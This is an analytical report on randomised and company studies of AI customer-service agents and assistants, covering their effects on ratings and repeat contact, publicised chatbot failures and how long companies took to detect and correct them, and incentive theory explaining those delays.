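Court cases each cover one conversation, usually one that went badly, so measuring how automation affects customers in general requires comparing similar customers who did and did not receive it. The surest way to make the groups similar is to assign the software at random, as Alibaba did in two experiments on Taobao in 2024. An AI agent that took over chats from human workers got much lower ratings than they did, while an AI assistant that drafted replies for human workers raised their ratings slightly. Neither clearly changed how often customers came back about the same problem. Two companies reported better results with newer AI in 2026, but they compared it mainly with their own older software.

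### An AI agent in place of a human

Alibaba developed its AI agent in May 2024. The agent used a large language model to identify the customer's issue, ask follow-up questions, and then follow the same written procedures as the company's human workers. In a study reported in May 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 647 workers whom Alibaba had randomly divided into two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the AI agent on standardised requests and handled all their other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without it. Taobao's routing system assigned customers without regard to group, so both groups received similar customers.

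The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were standardised enough for the AI agent. In these "AI-eligible" chats, average duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five. The researchers also ran the analysis by hour instead of by day and found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 percentage points. Repeat contact probably stayed the same or rose slightly.

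The AI agent also handled fairly easy chats. Of the chats it finished alone, 73% were about payments and only 3% were about after-sales problems, which make up almost half of all Taobao chats.

### Results by type of escalation

About two-thirds of the AI agent's chats ended up with a human. To see how both these chats and the rest turned out, the researchers matched each one with a chat that a control-group worker had handled from start to finish. They matched on subject, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

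| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
| The algorithm escalated because the request was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
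| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| The algorithm escalated because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

The table gives two figures for duration because the study measured it on a logarithmic scale and then read the results as percentages, which works well only for small changes. The study reports that chats the AI agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter than the human ones, but they were actually about 48% shorter.

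When a request was simply beyond the AI agent, a human took over early. Customers ended up about as satisfied as if a human had handled the whole chat, though the chat took about a fifth longer.

Frustrated customers fared worst. The algorithm usually detected their frustration late in the chat, and they were 6 percentage points more likely to come back within a week than customers in the paired human chats. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. Customers in both groups began in a similar mood, but everyone in the AI group had become frustrated, while some in the human group stayed calm. Some of the AI group would have been angry with any agent, so the gap overstates the AI agent's effect. The ratings may exaggerate the gap too. Customers rated 23% of the chats in this comparison, against 16% in the comparison for chats that the AI agent finished alone, probably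 because angry people were keener to respond.

The bias instead favors the chats that the AI agent finished alone, which makes their low ratings more worrying. These chats should have gone better than average because the request stayed within the AI agent's abilities and the algorithm detected no frustration. Customers still rated them 0.858 points below the human chats.

Weighting each group's change in ratings by its share of chats gives an overall fall of about 0.45 points, close to the main estimate of 0.412. About two-thirds of that fall comes from chats that the AI agent finished alone. A manager who judged the AI agent by its containment rate would have counted all 3,874 of those chats as successes.

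### How the average hid the loss

Across all chats, the AI agent looked harmless or even helpful. Average chat duration fell by 3.2%. Repeat contact rose by 0.3 points and ratings rose by 0.055, but neither change was statistically significant.

The loss disappeared for two reasons. AI-eligible chats were a small part of the total, and ratings rose by 0.091 on the chats that workers in the AI group handled themselves. A rough weighted sum shows how the two combine:

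- AI-eligible chats: 5.8% × −0.412 = −0.024
- All other chats: 94.2% × +0.091 = +0.086
- Total: +0.062

This is close to the study's own estimate of 0.055. The calculation is rough because the researchers averaged ratings by worker and day and did not count every chat equally.

The gains and losses mostly fell on different customers. Someone with a complicated complaint got a slightly more attentive human, while someone with a question about a payment got a chat she liked much less. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would begin to fall once AI-eligible chats passed about 18% of the total. The effects might change, though, because workers with fewer chats of their own could give each one even more attention.

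The improvement in the other chats is surprisingly large given how little work the AI agent took on. Workers in the AI group switched away from each of their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats, when the average time away was 213 seconds. Six seconds seems too little to raise ratings by almost a tenth of a point. In the hour-by-hour analysis, ratings rose by only 0.058, so the benefit is probably real but may be smaller than the main result suggests.

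### Why ratings and repeat contact disagreed

For the chats that the AI agent finished alone, ratings fell sharply but repeat contact did not change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI agent solved problems about as well as humans but communicated in a way that customers liked less. This is plausible because the AI agent and the humans followed the same procedures. If the rules did not allow a refund, neither could give one, so a customer who got the AI agent would have lost a more pleasant conversation but not a refund, which matters more.

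Another possibility is that some customers gave the chat one star, gave up and never wrote again.

In one chat from the study's appendix, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer kept asking where the money was until a human took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. If the customer had believed the AI agent or given up, the chat would have counted as contained, and the missing money would have shown up in the repeat-contact figures only if the customer wrote again within a week.

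Choosing between these explanations would require checking accounts or reading a sample of chats to see whether the AI agent's answers were right. The researchers used a language model to score customers' mood and how hard workers tried after taking over, but they did not report how often the AI agent was correct. The ratings are good evidence that customers disliked the service. Without accuracy data, the repeat contact figures are weaker evidence that it solved as many problems as before.

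### Why workers tried less hard with frustrated customers

Workers who took over from the AI agent put in less effort when the customer was already frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the AI agent had been unable to handle the request. They also asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative less often. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

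Wang and colleagues explain this with "learned helplessness", the psychological term for giving up after learning that effort makes no difference. On this account, workers see an angry customer, decide the chat is beyond saving and do the minimum. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is a guess, because the researchers did not ask workers what they were thinking.

Pay may also have played a part. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied workers' per-chat pay by a bonus based on service quality. For AI-eligible chats, the study describes only a payment per chat, whether the AI agent or a human finished it. The quality bonus apparently did not apply, so a worker who helped an angry customer would have earned no more for the chat than one who ended it quickly.

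Pay can't fully explain the drop in effort. The same terms seem to have covered every AI-eligible chat, yet effort dropped only when the algorithm called workers in for a frustrated customer. Workers made about as much effort when they took over on their own initiative as when the request was too hard for the AI agent. The missing bonus could still have made the problem worse, because calming someone down is harder than answering a question and workers had little to gain by doing it. A bonus for these chats would help if pay matters, but would make little difference if learned helplessness is the main cause. Alibaba did not vary the pay, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

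Some of the apparent drop in effort also comes from when human workers joined the chats. They contributed 43% of the exchanges in chats with frustrated customers and 65% in chats that were too hard for the AI agent, but they joined the chats with frustrated customers much later, when less of the conversation was left.

The pay scheme might also help explain the better ratings on other chats. The AI agent handled requests that seem to have earned no bonus, so workers could give more attention to the ones that did.

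Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the experiment ended. Repeat contact takes seven days to measure, so the company did not yet have complete figures for the last week of chats. The rollout also removed the control group, so Alibaba could not test whether ratings recovered as the AI agent improved or customers got used to it. The system is now more than two years old, and newer models may well communicate better, but customers who are already angry when a human takes over are likely to remain a problem, because better models do not remove the need to notice frustration early.

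### AI that drafts replies for human agents

Alibaba's other experiment ran earlier in 2024, from 23 January to 19 February, and humans handled every chat. The company gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new workers an assistant built on its own Qwen language models. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's issue was and how to solve it. Workers used the suggestions in about one chat in five.

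*Generative AI in Action* covers about 2.56 million chats from these workers. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the issue by 8.2% (about three seconds) and the length of the whole chat by 1.1% (about six seconds). Ratings rose by 0.042 points, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points. These effects are small partly because workers ignored most of the suggestions. Workers who used the assistant in every chat would raise their ratings by an estimated 0.184 points. Customers of workers who used it also had less to do, sending shorter messages and fewer photos.

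Repeat contact within three days did not change. This result is much more certain than the one for the AI agent because the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction. According to the study, the assistant helped workers understand and answer customers but gave them no new power to fix problems. The rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same, and 38% of customers still came back about the same issue within three days.

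Together, the two experiments suggest that on Taobao, ratings depend a lot on how the conversation goes, while repeat contact depends more on what the company's rules allow. A company that wants fewer repeat contacts may therefore gain more by changing its refund rules than by improving its software.

### Did the assistant make the best workers worse?

*Generative AI in Action* divided workers into five groups by their average ratings before the experiment. Access to the AI assistant appeared to raise ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest group, but in the highest group it appeared to lower ratings by 0.283 points and raise repeat contact by 0.9 percentage points.

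The proposed explanation is that the assistant disrupted the routines of workers who were already good at handling several chats at once. Top workers who used it spent roughly a quarter more time away in other chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation. More of their customers came back within ten minutes, which is consistent with workers leaving problems unresolved. The study found no sign that top workers trusted the assistant too much, since they used it in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% in the lowest group.

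Chance could produce much of the same pattern, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Workers reach the top group partly because they are good and partly because they had a lucky month, with easy customers or generous raters. The next month their luck will probably be ordinary, so their ratings will tend to fall whatever software they use. Ratings in the bottom group tend to rise for the same reason.

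A control group can solve this problem if the analysis compares top workers who had the assistant with top workers who did not, because lucky workers without the assistant should slip back just as much. The study's regressions adjust for each worker's usual rating and for each day, but they do not appear to account for different changes over time in each of the five groups. If they don't, the estimated effect of the assistant includes some of the change due to luck.

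The results look as though this happened:

| Ratings before the experiment | Simple change in average rating, workers with the assistant | Estimated effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The estimated effects closely follow the simple before-and-after changes, which partly reflect luck. The size of the drop for top workers is also hard to believe. They used the assistant in fewer than one in five chats, so to lower their average by 0.283, it would have had to lower their score by about 1.5 points out of five in each chat where they used it, even though they could edit or ignore its drafts.

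The slower replies are separate evidence of disruption, but luck could affect them too, because a worker who happens to have a quick month will tend to get unusually good ratings. The assistant may have made some top workers worse, but this experiment does not establish that. The average results do not have this problem with luck, because they compare everyone who had the assistant with everyone who did not.

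### Other studies of assistance and voice AI

The best-known study of AI assistance in customer support is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. It appeared in a journal in 2025 but had circulated since 2023, so the assistant it studied, built on an OpenAI GPT model, is older than either of Alibaba's systems. The workers gave technical support to businesses, which involves longer and more complicated conversations than answering questions about online shopping. According to *Generative AI in Action*, the main finding was that workers resolved more problems per hour with the assistant, that less skilled and less experienced workers improved the most, and that average service quality did not change.

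If the company checks whether problems were resolved, problems resolved per hour is a better measure than chats per hour, because a worker can't raise it just by ending conversations early. The finding is good for customers if it means shorter queues, but it is less clear that each customer got a better answer.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the assistant helped new workers write and respond more like the best ones, which explains why weaker workers gained most. It also reports that customers' mood improved. In a telephone sales experiment covered in the same review, however, AI helped skilled agents more, while less skilled ones reported stress and lower morale. Assistance does not always narrow the gap between workers, and the kind of work seems to matter.

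Zhang and Narayandas studied another company, which gave its chat agents access to an AI assistant on different dates. In the appendices to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026), they check that these dates were unrelated to the agents' characteristics, because otherwise the company might have started with its best performers. Their results resemble those from Alibaba's assistant: agents replied faster and customers' messages became more positive. *Generative AI in Action* adds that agents' messages became more empathetic and informative.

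Wang and colleagues report that the assistant did badly when customers needed help to recover from an earlier service failure. A summary from Harvard concludes that companies using several AI systems in sequence should not treat them as independent. A chatbot that annoys a customer makes the next conversation harder for both the human agent and the AI assistant. This fits the results for Alibaba's frustrated customers. A company that measures the chatbot and the human agents separately could blame the agents for low ratings that the chatbot caused.

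Voice AI can also fail by mishearing the caller. *Voice-Based AI in Call Center Customer Service* (2023), by a different Wang with Huang, Hong and others, uses a natural experiment, a change the company made in the ordinary course of business. Wang and colleagues describe the result as mixed. The voice AI reduced complaints in some cases, but when it misheard people, more of them asked for a human and their outcomes got worse. The system dates from 2023 or earlier, and speech recognition has improved since then, so mishearing is probably less common now. Complaint counts also miss many small problems, since most people who have one never file a complaint.

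### Five AI agents at Nubank

Newer systems have done better, at least compared with what they replaced. In June 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported tests of five AI agents at Nubank. The changes below are in percentage points, and the satisfaction measure is again the transactional net promoter score.

| Subject | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with expert human agents |
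|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

Satisfaction rose for all five, and four of them also handled more requests without a human. The fifth handled slightly fewer, which the bank attributed to temporary technical failures. These results are encouraging because improving one of these measures usually worsens the other.

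The card-delivery agent probably improved so much because later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card, which is what customers need when their card goes missing. The first version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to a human. Alibaba's assistant, by contrast, could make a conversation smoother but could not offer customers anything new. Better models also helped. Nubank tried versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and the GPT-5 version did better with customers.

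The gains in these tests may be smaller than they look. The starting point for card delivery was weak. Nubank also tried ten new versions there and highlighted the best, and the best of ten results is usually partly due to luck. Gupta and colleagues do not give a margin of error for these results. Luck cannot explain an improvement of 37 points, but it might explain the 4.5 points for credit limits.

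Nubank, like Klarna, did not randomly assign customers to human or AI agents. Humans probably handle more of the difficult cases, so the true gap may be wider than the table shows. The gap is already wide in debt management, where the AI agent improved by 40 points but still scored almost 24 points below human agents. Worse service could also do the most harm there, because people who can't pay their debts have more at stake than people waiting for a card.

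### Fewer wrong answers at T-Tech

The strongest evidence that a newer AI agent helped customers comes from T-Tech, a technology company that reported its results in November 2026. Its AI agent answers customers' questions about referral bonuses. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, with extra training that rewarded claims it could support from the company's rules and customer records. It can look up information but can't change accounts.

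*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an eight-day experiment in which T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the AI agent or to its existing scripted chatbot. Each group had about 17,500 conversations, and customers in both could end up with a human operator.

| | Scripted chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
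| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Containment rose by 17.5 points while errors and repeat contact fell, so the increase probably didn't come only from customers who couldn't reach a human. Human operators also spent 30% less time per customer. The review of errors is more convincing than most company figures because the reviewers did not know which system had handled a conversation, and at least three out of five had to agree on the type of error.

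Most of the improvement came from a drop in irrelevant actions. The scripted chatbot took actions unrelated to what the customer needed in 17.1% of the reviewed interactions, and the AI agent did so in 1.5%. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, though this could be chance.

The AI agent's reduction in repeat contact shrank over time. After 48 hours, its customers were 5.2 percentage points less likely than the chatbot's to have come back, but after five days the difference was only 2.9 points. Some of those who came back later may have accepted an answer about when a bonus would arrive, then written again when it did not. A company that measured repeat contact for only two days would have overestimated the improvement.

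At T-Tech, satisfaction fell slightly even though the service made far fewer errors and repeat contact declined. The fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and only about one customer in ten answered the survey, but the result is still a reason not to rely on ratings. At Alibaba, ratings fell without a clear change in repeat contact.

An earlier trial at T-Tech also showed how a plausible measure of quality can mislead. The company had trained one version of the AI agent to write more like its human operators, and an AI judge preferred that version's answers in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. But with real customers, it closed fewer conversations without a human (78.6%, compared with 84.4% for the version T-Tech eventually chose), and reviewers found serious errors in more of its conversations (2.8%, compared with 0.9%).

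T-Tech did not test the AI agent against human operators, so the results support replacing a poor chatbot with a better one but do not show whether customers would be better off talking to a person. The study also covered a narrow subject with written rules, where an AI agent has most of what it needs to answer correctly.

In the first 25 days after T-Tech launched the AI agent, reviewers found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, more than in the experiment but less than half the scripted chatbot's rate. Average satisfaction was about 4.1, down from 4.38 in the experiment. The company points out that the mix of customers and requests may have changed, so these figures do not prove that the service got worse.

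## How did the problems come to light, and how long did it take?

T-Tech knew its AI agent's error rate after launch because its reviewers kept reading the agent's consultations. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake from a customer with a screenshot, and Commonwealth Bank backed down after the staff's union disputed the bank's account of call volumes. The delay ranged from a few moments to 21 months, depending on the case and which dates one compares.

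### The documented cases

Where the dates allow, the table gives the detection lag, which is the time from deployment, or from the first public claim of success, until the company acknowledged a problem. For the three companies whose launch dates are unknown, the count starts from the chatbot's wrong answer instead.

| Case | Starting point | First known warning | Who raised it | Public acknowledgement | Time taken |
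|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Public claim, 27 February 2024 | 2024, exact date unclear | A technology writer who tested the chatbot | 8 May 2025 | 14 months |
| Commonwealth Bank | Launch, June 2025 | By 21 August 2025, exact date unclear | Staff, through their union | 21 August 2025 | 7 to 12 weeks |
| Air Canada | Wrong answer, 11 November 2022 | 5 February 2023 | The customer | None known | 15 months to the ruling |
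| Aesthetify | Wrong answer, April 2025 | A week later | A consumer association | None known | About 13 months to the ruling |
| BMW Toronto | Wrong offer, probably May 2026 | Moments later | A salesperson | By 11 June 2026 | Up to six weeks |
| Alibaba's AI agent | Start of the test, 15 August 2024 | During the test | Customers, through their ratings | May 2026, in a research paper | About 21 months |

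Klarna's starting date is the date of the press release covered by Fortune (2024). The chatbot had been live for about a month by then, so counting from the launch gives 15 months. The range for Commonwealth Bank is wide because the union gave only the month of the launch. The bank confirmed the job cuts on 29 July, as Reuters (2025) reported, and withdrew them 23 days later. The date for BMW Toronto comes from *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, a story by Harris (2026) for the broadcaster CBC. She wrote on 11 June that the customer had decided the month before to sell his car.

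### When staff knew, when managers accepted it, and when the public heard

Press accounts often conflate the dates when front-line staff noticed a problem, when managers accepted that it existed, and when the company disclosed it publicly. The Air Canada case is the best documented, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the emails in its decision. Moffatt sent the screenshot on 5 February 2023. Three days later, and 89 days after the chatbot gave the wrong answer, an employee admitted that its words were misleading.

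The decision gives no date on which managers accepted the error. The airline contested the claim for another year, but its managers may already have known the chatbot was wrong, since the airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that the airline said it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed. When Ars Technica checked the airline's website after the ruling, the chatbot appeared to be disabled.

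Klarna's change of course is harder to date. In September 2025 Siemiatkowski told Reuters that "in the last six months we have been trying to course correct", according to Business Day's *Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI* (2025). That puts the change in about March, two months before the Bloomberg interview, but he was discussing all of Klarna's use of AI to cut costs, so March is only a rough date for customer service. Fisher traces the change to a February post on X, in which Siemiatkowski wrote that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!", but that is not an admission of a problem. He later said on a podcast that he had challenged the "focus on cost" inside the company, but CX Dive does not report when he did so.

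Klarna's published documents don't settle the matter. The passages Fintech Takes quotes from Klarna's 2025 share prospectus mention falling service costs but not falling quality. The American stock-market regulator, the SEC (2024), had sent Klarna more than 50 comments on an earlier draft. In one, it asked why the company's preferred profit measure left out customer service costs, an accounting question that would not have uncovered bad service.

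*Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reports that three employees told Business Insider in September 2025 that Klarna had moved people from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service. They did not say when anyone first noticed that service had got worse.

In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied when a skilled human handled them. If he based this on Klarna's own ratings, the company has separate scores for simple and complex problems and could probably work out when they diverged.

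Siemiatkowski also disputes that Klarna was retreating from AI. Eight days after the Bloomberg interview, Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO* that Siemiatkowski called the headlines wrong. He said the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. (At launch, Klarna had equated 2.3 million conversations with the work of 700, so it was probably counting something different by 2025.) On his account, the 14 months were the time he took to criticise the focus on cost in public, and Klarna never discovered a failure of the chatbot.

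The three dates are much closer together at Commonwealth Bank. The Finance Sector Union attacked the job cuts in its first notice, on 28 July, but did not mention rising calls. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says its members reported the increase, but it does not say when.

Going by the union's account, managers may have accepted only in August that the increase would last. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* quotes the bank's chairman, Paul O'Malley, as later telling its annual meeting, "We made a mistake." The three-week review that Crozier reported is the only public clue to when managers changed their minds.

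Alibaba had the relevant data almost immediately, because customers could rate each chat as soon as it ended. No published account says who at the company looked at the ratings, or when. Bingxin Jia, one of the five people who wrote the study, works at Alibaba, so at least one employee knew the result before publication. Analysing the data and writing the paper probably took most of the 21 months.

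Alibaba launched the AI agent the day after its test ended. It had earlier done the same with the assistant that drafts replies, according to *Generative AI in Action*. The two next-day launches suggest that the company did not wait for a full analysis of either test.

### What each route can find

Front-line staff catch a chatbot's mistake fastest when they have to act on it next. BMW Toronto's chatbot had invited the customer to come in that afternoon, so an employee had good reason to check the price it had offered. The salesperson phoned "moments later", according to the CBC story quoted by The Autopian. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) also says a human employee spotted the error. If the chatbot had offered too little, the customer might have sold the car elsewhere, and the staff might never have read the conversation.

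Staff at Commonwealth Bank could see that calls were rising, which the bank's figure of 2,000 calls saved a week could not show. But they couldn't see what had happened to customers who never reached them. They were also defending their colleagues' jobs, so their reports needed checking against call records. A union can help by gathering reports from many workers and pressing the employer for its data. The Finance Sector Union was still collecting accounts of workloads after the reversal, according to its *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. Klarna's support agents worked for outside suppliers, so their observations may have had to go through more steps to reach Klarna's managers.

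Customers can find errors that staff never see, though often only when they try to act on a wrong answer. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, so a seven-day repeat contact measure like Alibaba's could have detected the problem in November 2022 if the airline had linked refund applications to earlier chats. The airline admitted the problem only after Moffatt produced a screenshot, which many customers would not have kept.

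Complaints arrive one at a time, and an employee can settle or refuse one without asking how many other people read the same answer. Repeat contact figures include everyone who contacts the company again, but not those who give up or believe the wrong answer.

Journalists can get a problem fixed quickly once they hear about it, as CBC did at BMW Toronto. Writers can also test a chatbot themselves, as Gergely Orosz did with Klarna's. A few test chats can expose obvious limits but can't show whether customers are worse off than before.

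Press retellings can also get the facts wrong. In his September article, Fisher wrote that Commonwealth Bank's customers "flooded the bank with unresolved issues" and that it was backtracking "within days". Neither the bank's statement nor the union's mentions unresolved issues, and the reversal came more than three weeks after the bank confirmed the cuts. Incident databases that draw on news reports will have the same gaps and can repeat the same errors. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, has the same date as CBC's story.

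Tribunals are slow, but they produce the most reliable dates because both sides submit their correspondence as evidence. They rule only on disputes that the parties haven't settled. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a C$200 goodwill coupon, and there might have been no ruling if Moffatt had accepted it. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the lawyer Barry Sookman wondered whether the airline would have been better off settling, but added that nobody knew whether it had tried. The Commonwealth Bank dispute left even less on the record, because the bank backed down before the next hearing and the public never saw the call figures the union had demanded.

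Experiments can find losses that no single customer could notice. A customer who gives an AI agent two stars cannot know that they would have given a human three. Alibaba needed only 17 days of chats to measure the difference, and Wang and colleagues could also separate the customers who did worse from those who did slightly better, which the complaints and news stories in the other cases could not have shown.

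A short experiment is less useful for detecting rare mistakes or harm that takes time to appear. The AI agent began 11,069 supervised chats, so an error that affects one customer in 10,000 would have turned up about once. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for a claim, she may discover the mistake months after the test has ended.

### The cases nobody hears about

The table includes only cases that became public, which distorts the lags in both directions. Suppose 100 companies each launch a chatbot with a serious fault. Seventy find it within a week and fix it quietly, 20 take a year, and ten never find it. If only five of the companies that took a year end up in the news, the table would show a lag of one year and omit both the quick fixes and the faults that were never found.

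The 90 companies that found their fault took about 12 weeks on average. That average excludes the other ten, which did not find theirs and whose customers may be the worst off. A researcher who relied on news reports would see five cases and conclude that discovery takes a year.

BMW Toronto's error is a rare example of one that was caught quickly and still made the news. CBC covered it because the dealership withdrew the offer after the salesperson noticed the mistake, instead of honouring the price.

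Problems are also easier to expose at companies that make public claims. The 45 job cuts at Commonwealth Bank were the first it had openly attributed to AI, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*. If the bank had given no reason for the cuts, the union would have had no claim about falling call volumes to dispute. Klarna also drew scrutiny because of its public claims. A company that replaced the same number of agents and said nothing would probably not appear in the table.

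Averaging the lags in the last column would be a mistake even without these biases, because they begin and end with different events. The Air Canada case alone has three possible lags: three days from the screenshot to the employee's admission, 89 days from the wrong answer to the admission, or 15 months from the wrong answer to the ruling. The lags also can't show which routes of discovery are faster. Staff at BMW Toronto found the error much faster than Air Canada's customer did, but an offer that is C$7,000 too high is easier to spot than a wrong sentence about refunds.

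In two of the cases, though, the dates show the delay between finding an error and putting it right. BMW Toronto's salesperson knew about the mistake within moments, but the customer waited up to six weeks for the dealership to honour its offer. An Air Canada employee conceded the error on 8 February 2023, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay just over a year later.

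## Why did companies take so long to act?

BMW Toronto and Air Canada took much longer to act on an error than to find it. The most likely reason for delays like these is that the savings from automation are immediate and easy to count, while the losses are hard to count, come later and usually appear in another department's accounts. A less charitable explanation is that some companies knowingly profit when customers give up. Both explanations rest mainly on economic theory, experiments and contract terms, because companies seldom publish what their managers knew or what the managers' bonuses depended on.

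### Paying for what a company can count

A head of support who has just bought a chatbot can spend the next week trying to raise its containment rate or reading conversations to check whether its answers were right. Software tracks containment automatically, but accuracy is measured only if someone pays reviewers to do it.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how an employer should pay for a job like this. In one of its examples, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity and writing.

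In the simplest version of the model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task brings more effort into it, but some of that effort comes out of the other task. If the measure is exact, the best bonus for each extra hour on the measured task is:

bonus = V₁ − k × V₂

V₁ is what an extra hour on the measured task is worth to the employer, and V₂ is what an extra hour on the unmeasured task is worth. The number k is how many hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. (The full formula also shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay.)

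Suppose an extra hour on containment is worth $60 to the company and an extra hour of checking answers is worth $100. If each hour on containment takes half an hour away from checking, the best bonus is $60 − 0.5 × $100, or $10 an hour. If it takes away 36 minutes or more, the company should pay no containment bonus, even though it can measure containment perfectly.

The result is more extreme if the worker doesn't mind which task she does and only her total hours tire her. Even the smallest bonus on the measured task then draws all her effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a homeowner who can easily tell whether a builder finished on time but can't measure his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality. This assumes that people do a fair amount of good work without a bonus, which seems right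 for most builders and most support managers. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this result explains why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality while commercial building contracts often do, since commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality. They concede that home projects may also change too often for a deadline to mean much.

The model helps explain the delay because looking for unsolved problems is also unmeasured work. A manager who spends a week reading contained conversations has no figure to show for it, and if she finds that customers need more access to humans, providing it will lower her containment rate.

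The model doesn't explain why a company would offer a strong containment bonus, because the employer in it foresees what each bonus will do and so would never overpay for containment. The public accounts of Klarna and Commonwealth Bank don't cover how either company paid the managers who ran support. The nearest documented case is Alibaba, which apparently left its quality bonus out of workers' pay for chats that suited the AI agent.

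### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Perhaps employers pay for the wrong thing because they have come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes it as a consequence of turning a company's strategy into a set of performance measures. A strategy such as "help customers quickly and well" is vague, so employers focus instead on a precise number, such as 70% on a dashboard.

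*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports two experiments that varied whether managers' pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal. Managers tended to use a measure as a substitute for the strategy, but they did so less when their pay depended on several measures. This is probably because imperfect measures of the same goal sometimes disagree, so people are more likely to remember that none of them is the goal.

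Basing a manager's bonus on several measures helps only if they all measure the intended goal. Containment, deflection and handle time all measure cost, and none of them measures whether customers get their problems solved.

Surrogation means mistaking a measure for the thing it is supposed to measure, whereas Goodhart's law usually brings to mind people gaming a target they know is flawed. Suppose one chatbot contains 80% of conversations and solves 60% of problems, while another contains 70% and solves 66%. A manager with a containment bonus might choose the first, knowing that it solves fewer problems. Under surrogation, she would choose it even without a bonus, because she would believe that higher containment meant better service.

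The two managers would also delay for different reasons. The one with the bonus has a motive to keep quiet about customers who gave up. The other doesn't think to look for them, and she might change her mind in an afternoon if someone showed her a hundred unsolved conversations. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of manager they are dealing with. The IRS's planned measure of "inquiries resolved", which counts every answered call, looks like surrogation, but officials may have chosen it only because answered calls were easier to count.

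The experiments are good evidence that pay affects the habit, but they can't show how many of the 14 months between Klarna's first claims and its change of tone were due to that effect.

### Savings in one budget, losses in another

A company can also delay even when everyone in it understands the problem. Suppose a support department saves $6 each time it blocks an escalation to a human, and the company loses $300 in profit when a customer leaves. Blocking an escalation loses money for the company as a whole if it raises the customer's chance of leaving by more than 2 percentage points, because 2% of $300 is $6.

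Now suppose the department blocks 10,000 escalations a month and the chance of leaving rises by 3 points. The department saves $60,000 a month. The company eventually loses 300 of those customers, worth $90,000. If they leave six months later, when their contracts come up for renewal, the running totals look like this:

| End of month | Support department's savings | Lost profit from departures | Company as a whole |
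|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $360,000 | $0 | +$360,000 |
| 12 | $720,000 | $540,000 | +$180,000 |
| 18 | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 | $0 |
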